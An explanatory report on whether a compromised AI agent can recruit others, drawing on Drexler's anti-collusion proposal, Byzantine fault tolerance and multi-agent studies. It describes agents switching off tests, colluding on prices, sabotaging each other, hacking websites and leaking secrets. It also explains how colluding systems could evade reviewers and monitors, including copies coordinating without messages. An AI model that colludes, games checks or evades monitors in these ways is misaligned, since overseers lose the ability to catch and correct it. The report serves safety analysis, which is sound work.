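# Whether one compromised AI agent can be prevented from recruiting others

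## What recruitment is, and what independence would have to mean

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result, then repeats. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Most organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted do not yet connect their agents on purpose. The main exception is programming, where commercial coding tools already start several worker agents in parallel.

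People who rely on many agents often hope that a bad one will stay alone because the others will refuse to follow it and may report it. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News reported in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* that the agents divided the tasks among themselves.

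A software company might put ten copies of one model to work on its code. A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and all ten copies have the same weights. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own task and history. One might repair the payment page while another writes documentation. An instance's context is all the input it has when it acts, including instructions, messages, open files and notes from earlier work. Some of that context is private to the instance, but some is shared because all ten read the same code repository, notes file and message board.

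Suppose agent 1 gets its work accepted by switching off the automatic tests, which the company forbids. Agent 1 is then a compromised agent, a term that covers any agent on a forbidden course, whether an attacker, an error or its own misbehaviour put it there. It leaves a note recommending the trick. If agent 2 reads the note and switches off tests that it would otherwise have left running, agent 1 has recruited agent 2. Recruitment is a claim about what would have happened without agent 1, so agent 2's behaviour alone can't establish it. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, made this comparison. In 66 of 152 episodes in which a peer pressed for a secret, one model gave it away after its operator had told it not to, and it did so in none of the control episodes. If agents 1 and 2 then coordinate towards the forbidden end, they collude. If agent 2's failure causes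 failures in others, which cause more in turn, the company has a cascading failure.

This report tests the claim that if one agent goes bad, independent agents will not follow. Some of the claim's appeal comes from the two meanings of "independent." In statistics, two agents are independent when knowing that one misbehaved does not change the probability that the other will. This definition makes the claim nearly true by definition and of little use to an engineer. In everyday talk about software, agents are independent when they run separately, each on its own task. The claim is then empirical and may well be false, since ten instances on ten machines can still share a great deal.

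### Three routes to the same head count

Suppose the company finds on Monday morning that all ten agents have switched off their tests. An instruction or idea may have passed between them, as with agent 1's note. The extreme form is prompt infection, in which malicious instructions inside agents' messages copy themselves from one agent to the next. Such a spread can grow if its reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects, is above 1.

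The agents may also have imitated one another without exchanging messages. Each could see in the repository that its neighbours' tests were off, and turned off its own.

Or the ten may never have noticed each other, and may have acted alike because they had the same weights, the same order to finish by Monday and the same badly written tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harmless example. Thirty agents built on one model came online at the same moment to write a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

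Recruitment is harder to distinguish from a common cause when agents share files. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson distinguishes between spread from one agent to another and spread that starts in the environment, such as when a feature of a shared code repository leads astray every agent that encounters it. A note in a shared file could be either. If agent 1 wrote it, its effect on the others is recruitment, even though it reached them through a file. If the company's own manual contained the same advice, the manual is a common cause.

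Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish newspaper report, describes an experiment in which Xinrui Shi, Diyi Yang and Yanzhe Zhang found all three patterns. Pairs of agents checked each other's work and earned a joint bonus for correct verdicts. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so obeying the rules meant rejecting good work and losing the bonus. In 66% of rounds both agents approved anyway, but a count of broken rules doesn't distinguish between the patterns. Agents running on Gemini-3.7-Flash negotiated the breach openly in 90% of trials. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the most common pattern (62.5%) was that one agent took the risk and collected the bonus, and its partner then followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided in parallel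 to ignore the rule, without discussing it, in 68% of cases.

### The arithmetic of ten agents

Suppose each of the ten agents joins a forbidden course of action with probability 0.1. If they are independent, the probability that all ten join is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If a shared cause instead makes either all of them join or none, and they join with probability 0.1, all ten join in 1 run out of 10. The expected number of joiners is 10 × 0.1 = 1 in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average rate of misconduct per agent cannot tell the two systems apart.

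| How the ten agents are linked | Expected joiners | Chance that none joins | Chance that all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each joins with probability 0.1 | 1 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared cause decides for all, with probability 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| Agent 1 goes bad with probability 0.1 and recruits all the others, who never go bad alone | 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| A shared cause strikes in 1 run in 100; in the rest, each joins separately with probability of about 0.09 | 1 | 38% | 1 in 100 |

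The ten agents whose misbehaviour has a shared cause complete 90 runs in 100 with no misbehaviour, compared with 35 for the ten independent agents, so a short trial would favour the shared-cause arrangement even though it is more dangerous.

Recruitment by agent 1 and a shared cause produce the same distribution of how many agents go wrong, so more runs would not tell them apart. Removing agent 1 before work starts would, because the other nine then behave if agent 1 was the recruiter, but still go wrong together in 1 run out of 10 if the cause is shared.

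The case of the rare shared cause is perhaps the most useful for anyone who wants to argue for safety by multiplying small probabilities. Correlation measures how much agents tend to behave well or misbehave together, from 0 for independence to 1 for agents that always act alike. With a rare shared cause, the correlation between any two agents is only about 0.09, but the chance that all ten join is 100 million times what it would be under independence. Low correlation between pairs is therefore weak evidence that the whole group is safe, unless there is also reason to think that nothing influences all the agents at once.

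### What evidence separates the routes

Researchers who study human behaviour have long faced this problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" If Joey jumps and Ian follows, Joey's example may have inspired him. But they may have become friends because both like thrills, which also leads both to jump, or they may both be standing on a bridge that is falling down. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls these two rival explanations homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, and environmental confounding, which arises because people with ties also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. Both problems are acute for ten copies of one model in one repository,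 because the copies are alike from the start and share the same surroundings.

The remedy depends on whether the cause is recruitment or something the agents have in common. Shalizi and Thomas point out that restraining Joey tends to keep Ian off the rail only if there is contagion. Shutting down agent 1 is likewise a remedy for recruitment, but to address a common cause the company would have to change the instructions, the tests or the model.

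Shalizi and Thomas also showed that observation cannot in general establish whether Joey influenced Ian without strong assumptions. Joey's past conduct is evidence about some hidden trait he has. Since friends resemble each other, Joey's trait is evidence about Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's whether or not Joey influenced him.

Timing can rule out influence: if agent 2 switched off its tests before agent 1 wrote the note, the note did not cause it. Timing is much weaker evidence that influence occurred, since ten agents that reach the same bad test at different hours will fail one after another, which looks just like a spread. Records of who read what can also rule out influence, because an agent that never opened the notes file, and never received its contents from another agent, cannot have got the idea from it. But even if agents that read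 the file cheat more often than those that didn't, the file may not be the reason. An agent that is stuck and looking for a shortcut is more likely to open the file, and probably also more likely to cheat without it.

Researchers usually can't replay a situation with people to test whether one person influenced another, but they often can with software agents. To test whether a note led an agent to cheat, an investigator can restore all the agents to their state before the note, delete or reword only that message, and run the system many times, since a model's output varies from run to run. An easier check is to give another copy of the agent the same task without access to the notes. If the agent with access cheats more often than this copy, the difference is presumably due to influence.

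Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, isolated imitation with a controlled change of this kind. For each of 13 models, they set up parallel "worlds" in which agents exchanged no messages. One after another, the agents picked four songs from the same list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one world of 1,440 agents, no agent could see earlier recommendations. In 16 other worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw the running counts of recommendations.

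When the counts were hidden, two random halves of a population gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations, as one would expect from many copies of one model with the same tastes. When the counts were visible, worlds with the same model and the same songs ended up with very different shares, so neither the weights nor the songs can explain the difference. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the hidden-count world did. This was true of all 13 when the most recommended songs were also placed at the top of the list.

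Models built to reason at length before answering were less prone to this, and the outcomes of the other models were nearly twice as unpredictable. Recommending a song is harmless, and no agent had to break a rule to follow the crowd. The experiment therefore shows that imitation alone can change what a population of agents does, but not how often it would lead them to do things their instructions forbid.

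### Independent in what respect

Two agents can be independent in any one of their weights, context, goals or permissions without being independent in the others.

Agents have independent weights if they run on different models, preferably ones trained differently. The ten copies have no such independence. Reid and colleagues warn that all instances of a single design can share the same flaw, which has no analogue in a workforce of employees who think independently. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* applies the same reasoning to AI reviewers with a shared training heritage, which may all be wrong in the same way when they agree. Different weights address that problem, but two different models can still read and obey the same malicious note.

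Independence of context means that agents read neither common material nor each other's output. The company can give copies of a model this independence by keeping them apart, but doing so prevents most collaboration. Separation blocks messages and imitation, but the copies still share the same weights. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several of them, in separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

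Differing goals are a less reliable barrier to recruitment than one might expect. Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The instances disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, although with one model, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Their conflicting goals hindered recruitment, but several agents still misbehaved at once. Separate goals do not rule out collusion either. In a pricing game, Anthropic told each of three to eight sellers to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still used a public board of listings to match prices to the penny.

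Permissions determine which files and passwords each agent can access and whether it can release code to customers. The company might let nine agents propose changes and allow only agent 10 to publish them. Agent 1 then cannot publish anything alone, but it can ask agent 10 to do so. Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when it mistakenly treats a request as properly authorised and uses its permission on behalf of an agent that lacks it. Reid and colleagues trace this weakness to systems that pass work from agent to agent without checking at each step whether the person or organisation in charge authorised it.

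## Eric Drexler's proposal: many separate systems that have no reason to collude

Agents that run separately may still share a great deal, but engineers could try to design them without that sharing. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had earlier written books on nanotechnology, proposed a way to do so in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. People may need superhuman AI to help make AI safe, but they could not simply trust any one system's answers. Other systems could check the answers, but many researchers assumed that the checkers would collude with the system they were checking, a worry that Drexler set out to answer.

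Drexler wrote about oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. He accepted that each oracle might be far more capable than any person and willing to deceive, and claimed only that people can arrange such systems so that colluding to deceive people is a losing strategy. He republished the argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. The 2025 version extends the argument to large projects. Competing models propose and criticise plans, people choose a plan with AI advice, specialised agents carry out small pieces of it, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

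### What a colluder needs

Suppose one system proposes a piece of software with a hidden back door and ten others review it. The back door gets through only if none of the reviewers reports it. Drexler lists six conditions that make this kind of collusion easier and six that make it harder. Economists who study cartels have a similar list. They say collusion is easier when there are few firms, and when those firms deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do.

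Drexler would make an AI that proposes collusion need many partners, and would have its plan fail unless all of them join. The second condition matters because adding more systems can otherwise help the colluder. Suppose an AI wants to get software past reviewers, each of which would independently agree to collude with probability 0.1. If it needs only one accomplice, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one among ten reviewers and a 96% chance among thirty. But if a single objection stops the software, each extra reviewer makes the plan more likely to fail.

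Collusion also needs an aim that the reviewers share. Drexler would use systems with different training histories and give them opposed tasks, so that a reviewer does well by finding the faults that the proposer wants to hide. But their interests must be opposed on the issue that matters. If a reviewer is rewarded for each fault it finds, the proposer could plant ten trivial ones for it to find in return for silence about the back door, and both would benefit.

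The proposer and the reviewer need a way to communicate before they can strike a bargain. Drexler would let information flow only along a few designed paths. A reviewer that receives the code and can send only a verdict, and only to a person, has little room to negotiate, though the proposer could still send it a message through the code, such as a comment addressed to reviewers.

The proposer must then trust the reviewer to keep its promise. Members of a human cartel can punish a cheat the next time they deal with it. Drexler proposes using fixed models with no memory of earlier problems and little view of what the other models did, so a reviewer that cheated would face no retaliation.

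Finally, systems that collude need common knowledge of their situation, meaning each knows the circumstances, knows that the others know them, and so on. Drexler would give each system only the information its task requires. A reviewer that doesn't know how many other reviewers there are, or what they have seen, cannot tell whether it would be caught if it stayed silent about a problem.

Drexler thinks these choices require little sacrifice, because designers have other reasons to make them. Varied proposals and varied critics produce better answers, and fixed models produce more stable answers. But the software company with its ten coding agents has made nearly the opposite choices.

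| What a colluder needs | What Drexler would build | The ten coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few partners, or a plan that survives an informer | Many systems, any one of which can expose the plan | Ten agents, any one of which can do damage without the rest |
| A shared aim | Different training, opposed tasks | The same weights and the same order to finish the code |
| A channel | A few narrow links | A repository, a notes file and a message board |
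| Trust from repeated dealings | Each problem handled afresh | Notes that persist from one task to the next |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Only what the task requires | Files that every agent can read |

The company made these choices because it wanted ten agents that could build on each other's work by sharing files. Drexler's argument applies only to systems that meet his conditions, so it gives the company no reason to expect that a bad agent will act alone.

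Drexler's argument also concerns systems that weigh whether to collude. An agent that obeys a malicious note because it mistakes the note for an order isn't weighing that choice, so opposed rewards may not stop it. Narrow communication channels could prevent this by keeping the note from reaching the agent.

### What ten reviewers are worth

Suppose the proposer must approach all ten reviewers, and each reports the proposal with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten always decide alike, the chance is 80%, the same as with one reviewer.

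Collusion can therefore be a losing strategy even though no single reviewer is reliable. With an 11% chance of success, the proposer comes out ahead on average only if success is worth more than eight times what it would lose if exposed. With an 80% chance, the threshold falls to a quarter of that loss.

The number of separate decisions matters more than the number of agents. If copies of one model always decide alike and different models decide independently, the same ten seats give very different protection:

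| Who fills the ten seats | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 80% |
| Two models, five copies of each | 64% |
| Five models, two copies of each | 33% |
| Ten different models | 11% |

Both assumptions are too simple. Copies with different tasks will sometimes decide differently, and researchers who have measured how similar different models are find that the models often make mistakes in the same cases.

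A rare shared cause can also give every reviewer the same blind spot. Suppose that in 1 run out of 10, something like an instruction never to question a colleague's work keeps every reviewer from reporting. In the other runs they decide independently, and each reviewer's overall chance of reporting is still 0.2. Ten reviewers then let the proposer through 17% of the time, compared with 11% if they were always independent. A hundred reviewers would still let it through 10% of the time, compared with about once in 5 billion runs if they were always independent. Beyond a certain point, the company gains more from finding the blind spot than from adding reviewers.

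A reviewer may also refuse the proposer's offer without reporting it, which leaves the proposer free to approach the next reviewer, so even a high rate of refusal may produce no reports. And a colluder may not meet a representative sample of agents. Anderson thinks that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board used in the July attack unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He suggests this may be why, when he wrote in August 2026, he had no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the others. If so, the relevant probability of a report is the one for agents already inclined to join, which could be well below the average.

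Giving every reviewer a veto also holds up more honest proposals. If each of ten independent reviewers wrongly objects to 1 honest proposal in 100, together they will hold up almost 10 in 100. A company that tires of these false alarms may start to require two or three objections to block a proposal, and a colluder could then succeed even if one reviewer objects.

### Whether capable systems would coordinate anyway

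Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, rejected the argument when Drexler republished it in 2022. He thought it was hubris to expect that people could get twenty systems, all much smarter than humans, to inform on one another when each would do better if they all cooperated.

He also sketched how the systems could cooperate without exchanging a message. Each would consider what kinds of system the others might be, estimate how likely those kinds are to cooperate, and cooperate if that likelihood was high enough. They would not need the same goals. Two systems that each want control of the world's resources are rivals, but both should prefer tossing a coin for control to letting people switch them both off, because the coin toss gives each an even chance of getting what it wants. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal.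 People would be left out of the deal because they cannot predict the systems well enough to take part.

If this is right, opposed tasks, narrow channels and the absence of memory all fail, because the systems can cooperate by predicting each other. Drexler's remaining defence is to limit what each system knows, but a sufficiently capable system might infer what its designers did not tell it. Yudkowsky thought opposed tasks could even add to the danger, because systems that look for each other's deceptions have to think about minds and deception, which he would rather a powerful system never did.

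Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. He had claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an arrangement that fails to resist it is not a counterexample. He had also considered the worst case, in which systems infer each other's existence from scraps of information. He argued that these systems would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had the job of judging them, and would conclude that colluding was risky. One critic thought the plan would work only with systems too limited to be useful. Drexler answered that it assumes no limit on intelligence.

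Drexler is right about the logic, but a company has to judge the particular arrangement it will use. One participant in the discussion made this point, and Drexler agreed that people must weigh how likely each approach is to work. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offered any measurements of that likelihood. They disagreed less about weaker systems than the tone of the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that designers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems could do enough good before someone built stronger ones. His objection therefore gives little reason to expect collusion among the coding agents of 2026, but it would be serious if people relied on the same design for much more capable systems.

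Others disputed the premise that having more systems makes collusion harder. One critic observed that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that informers make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberately making AI systems diverse can almost guarantee that they will fail to align with one another. The two observations can both be true, because a coup needs only enough supporters, while collusion in Drexler's design needs every system to take part.

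Proposals that use only two systems also depend on the systems having no reason to collude. In AI safety by debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. One commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but expected that two unconstrained debaters would become almost certain to collude as their capabilities grew.

### Copies that reason alike

Copies of one model pose a more immediate problem, because one copy's behavior is already a good guide to what another will do. Suppose two agents know of each other's misconduct, and each must decide once, without communicating, whether to report it. Each scores 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

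An agent that takes its partner's choice as fixed should report, since reporting scores 4 rather than 3 if the partner stays silent, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner reports. An agent that knows its partner is an exact copy may reason differently, because the copy will reach the same conclusion. Either both stay silent and score 3, or both report and score 1, so it should stay silent.

Silence can be the better choice even when the copy is inexact. If the partner makes the same choice with probability q, silence scores 3q on average and reporting scores q + 4(1 − q), so silence is better whenever q is above 2/3. Philosophers dispute whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about another's in this way, but a developer needs to know whether its models do. The commenter who raised this objection to Drexler knew of no way to build a model that reliably treats its copy as it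 would an unrelated model.

The objection is to the premise that the systems differ. If it is right, limits on channels and memory also become much less effective, because the two agents can collude without communicating or remembering anything. A related result in game theory does not require the agents to be copies. If two programs can read each other's code before they act, programmers can write them so that each cooperates if it verifies that the other will, even in a single-round game.

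Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that copies will give identical and possibly deceptive answers to identical questions, and that for some purposes designers must count many copies as a single source of information. That is the 80% case in the reporting example. He would use a different system, rather than a copy, where one system has to check another.

He still thought some constraints work on copies. If they can't communicate, they can't coordinate on anything that requires new knowledge only one of them has. Without a shared clock, they can't time a joint action. An auditor can also return a copy to a saved state and test it on many inputs, which makes deception riskier for the copy.

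For the ten coding agents, the limit on new knowledge is probably the most valuable of these. Suppose only agent 1 has discovered that switching off the tests gets work accepted. The other nine cannot join in until they learn of the trick, even if they would all use it immediately. Keeping the agents apart therefore delays misconduct that depends on one agent learning from another, but it does not help if each would discover the trick while doing its own task.

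### Where developers rely on independence today

AI developers that run many copies of one model rely on a weaker condition than Drexler's, which is that misbehaviour will be scattered or clumsy enough for someone to notice and stop it. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 sets out an argument of this kind in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, goes through it claim by claim in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

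Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which occurs over a broad range of inputs and so should show up in training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which occurs only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, it multiplies the probability of misalignment by the harm expected if it occurs and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic judges the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment to be low, though with less confidence than it has about the pervasive kind.

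Part of the case for the safeguards is similar to the example of the ten reviewers. A model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, so Anthropic would probably detect at least one and step in. If it has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. If all ten go through the same gap in the monitoring, that chance may be only 20%.

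Mowshowitz gives a reason to take the gap seriously. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Having so many chances to notice did not help, presumably because nobody was looking in the right place. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than other kinds, since the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

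Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, objects that Anthropic underestimates the risk of very widespread correlated failure. A trigger for misalignment that is too rare to show up in testing could affect a large part of the workforce at once if it lies in a code repository that all of a developer's own agents use. None of the agents would need a lasting secret goal or a signal to act. Evidence that today's models lack such goals is an important part of some safety arguments, but it would not rule out this kind of failure.

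Anderson considers Anthropic's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but expects many of its arguments to weaken as models become more capable and train more often in groups. He does not estimate how strongly failures are correlated. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's July attack, and he calls his reading of it somewhat speculative. The attack arose in evaluations where OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models less inclined to refuse. His remedy is close to Drexler's. He says the monitor should be a different model from those it watches, which is usually the case, and should ideally come from a different family, which is less common.

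Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) claimed "limited context-dependent misalignment" in the company's models. In April, Anthropic's risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview included a section on the constraints that keep such misalignment from spreading. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found no comparable discussion in the documents that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had published about their recent models. A developer that tests a model only before release is in effect assuming that the model's instances will not change one another afterwards.

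According to Redwood Research, Anthropic was confident about Mythos Preview mainly because the model could not plan carefully and stealthily enough to spread misalignment for long without people noticing. This reasoning relies on the recruiting model's limited abilities, so it will stop applying as models improve. It also doesn't show that other instances would refuse to follow a compromised one or would report it. Redwood Research largely agreed with the reasoning for Mythos Preview but expected models to overcome this limitation soon.

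Redwood Research also doubts another argument a developer might make, that attempts to spread misalignment will come at more or less random moments, so most will fail visibly and give warning. A misaligned agent that sees no good opportunity may not try at all, in which case attempts would cluster where they are most likely to succeed. A developer who caught a few clumsy attempts would then learn little about the chance of catching the next one.

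## Voting and hierarchy: designs that tolerate a few bad members

If a system could keep working after a few of its agents went bad, its developer would not need to predict which ones would or count on the others to report them. Engineers have long built computers this way, giving several processors the same calculation and taking a majority vote so that one broken processor cannot change the result.

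### Why one traitor defeats three generals

A processor that stops is easy to outvote, but one that sends different values to different parts of the system is much harder to handle, because the working processors may then disagree with each other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recasts this as a puzzle about generals camped around an enemy city. They communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. The traitors may do anything, and engineers now call a component that can misbehave in any way "Byzantine".

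With a commander and two lieutenants, one traitor is enough to make reliable agreement impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who heard "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

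A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision, even if the commander gave each a different order.

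In general, withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Six generals can't withstand two traitors, for example, because three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible. The procedure that works for four generals extends to larger groups by adding rounds in which lieutenants report what others reported, but the number of messages grows quickly:

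| Traitors to withstand | Generals needed | Messages to settle one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 |

These numbers apply when a traitor can lie about what someone else said. Suppose instead that the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the two lieutenants can compare them and know that he is the traitor. Three generals can then withstand one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues gave a procedure that works for any number of traitors. Among the ten coding agents, signatures would prevent agent 1 from misreporting what agent 2 wrote, but agent 2 could still follow a properly signed note that recommends switching off the tests.

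### What the theorem assumes

To use the theorem, a designer must know in advance the largest number of members that can be faulty at once. Loyal members must also follow the procedure exactly, and messages must arrive intact from senders the receiver can identify. Under these conditions, a group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty members.

If agent 1 recruits three others, there are four traitors, and the proof, though still correct, no longer covers the company's system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection, noting that the share of compromised agents can change while the system runs. It also objects that the classical theory assumes deterministic behaviour. This is only partly right, because the theorem holds however erratically the traitors behave. But majority voting does assume that all loyal members produce the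 same output from the same input, and a language model's output can vary from run to run.

A shared cause can push the number of bad agents past the limit even if no agent recruits another. Suppose again that each of the ten agents goes bad with probability 0.1. More than three go bad in about 1.3% of runs if they fail independently, but in 10% if a shared cause makes all ten fail together. As with Drexler's reviewers, adding more agents would not lower the 10% figure.

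Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Knight and Leveson showed that independently written versions of a program can still fail together, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) recounts, although engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) draws the lesson that using different providers or prompts does not by itself prove that the AI agents on a committee are independent.

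Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the agreed value is correct. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that if a faulty input device supplies meaningless values, their procedure can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. A bad instruction in the company's shared notes file is an input of this kind. Ten loyal agents could report its wording to each other accurately, agree on what it says and all obey it.

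### Chains, flat groups and hierarchies

Most teams of language models divide up the work instead of voting in this way, so the harm a faulty agent does depends on who reads its output. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this early on in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They ran six existing systems of two to five agents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each system faulty. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors directly into its messages. The other agents were not told that anything was wrong.

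Introducing errors cut average performance across four kinds of task by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat groups, where agents talk back and forth. The drop was only 5.5% in hierarchies, where an agent at the top judges the work of others. Huang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the top agent seeing several answers to the same question, so it has a chance to notice a bad one. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies, and because the six systems also differed in their number of agents and their roles.

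A hierarchy depends heavily on the agent that gives orders. Huang and colleagues found that code quality fell further when they corrupted the instructions of an agent that assigns work than when they corrupted those of an agent that carries it out. In one system, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict this ranking. It reports more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agents themselves were sound, but the researchers delayed, damaged or deleted messages between them. Under these faults, the arrangement they call flat completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy.

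The results differ because the labels mean different things in the two studies. In this hierarchy, a supervisor received evidence from a single worker and had nothing to compare it with. The flat arrangement was a chain with one extra link, which took the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. Almost all its advantage appeared when the fault hit the last handover of evidence, which the extra link bypassed. So in both studies it helped to give the deciding agent a second source or path for evidence, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

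The extra link would be much less useful against a compromised worker, which could send the same false evidence along both paths. The very low success rates also partly reflect strict scoring. In one run, Zhou and colleagues counted a correct final answer as a failure because the evidence for it had gone missing on the way.

### Four agents, one of them hostile

In theory, a team of four can withstand one traitor. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of this size in five fields, including healthcare and finance. It ran a benchmark of 300 attacks of six types and 100 harmless tasks on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. In one type of attack, which the researchers call Byzantine, they altered one agent's instructions so that it would give false answers or sabotage the work.

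On average, this attack succeeded in 44% of cases when a central agent directed the team, and in 47% both when agents took turns in a fixed order and when each agent chose who should go next. How the team was organised therefore made little difference. None of the three arrangements met the theorem's requirements, because the agents had different jobs and did not vote on the same question. In the legal team, for example, one agent did research, one analysed cases, one drafted documents and one checked compliance. No other agent repeated the research, so there were no other findings to compare it with if the researcher lied.

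An attack could succeed without the other three agents joining in, since the attacker could also give the bad agent harmful tools. But the results give little reason to expect teammates to refuse. In 28 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, the researchers recorded no refusals of the Byzantine attack. When the attack failed, it was almost always because the team did not manage to complete the harmful action. In a separate case, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them.

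Kavathekar and colleagues also instructed some agents to collude. These attacks succeeded in at most 16% of cases in all but one combination, but an attack counted as successful only if both colluders completed their part, and in several cases only one did. Because these agents were already under orders to collude, the experiment can't show how easily one agent could recruit another.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested a task closer to the generals' problem. They gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Even with no traitors present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of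 sixteen. Merely mentioning that traitors might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

They then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement, but the honest agents usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result. A company worried about recruitment would rather have its agents stall than follow a hostile one. But the hostile agents were instructed to prevent agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the honest ones would have responded to an agent trying to persuade them to choose a particular number. It does show that asking language models to agree is no substitute for a voting procedure. The theorem applies to members that carry out fixed steps, so a company that wants its guarantee would have to write those steps into ordinary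 software.

### Errors that spread without a traitor

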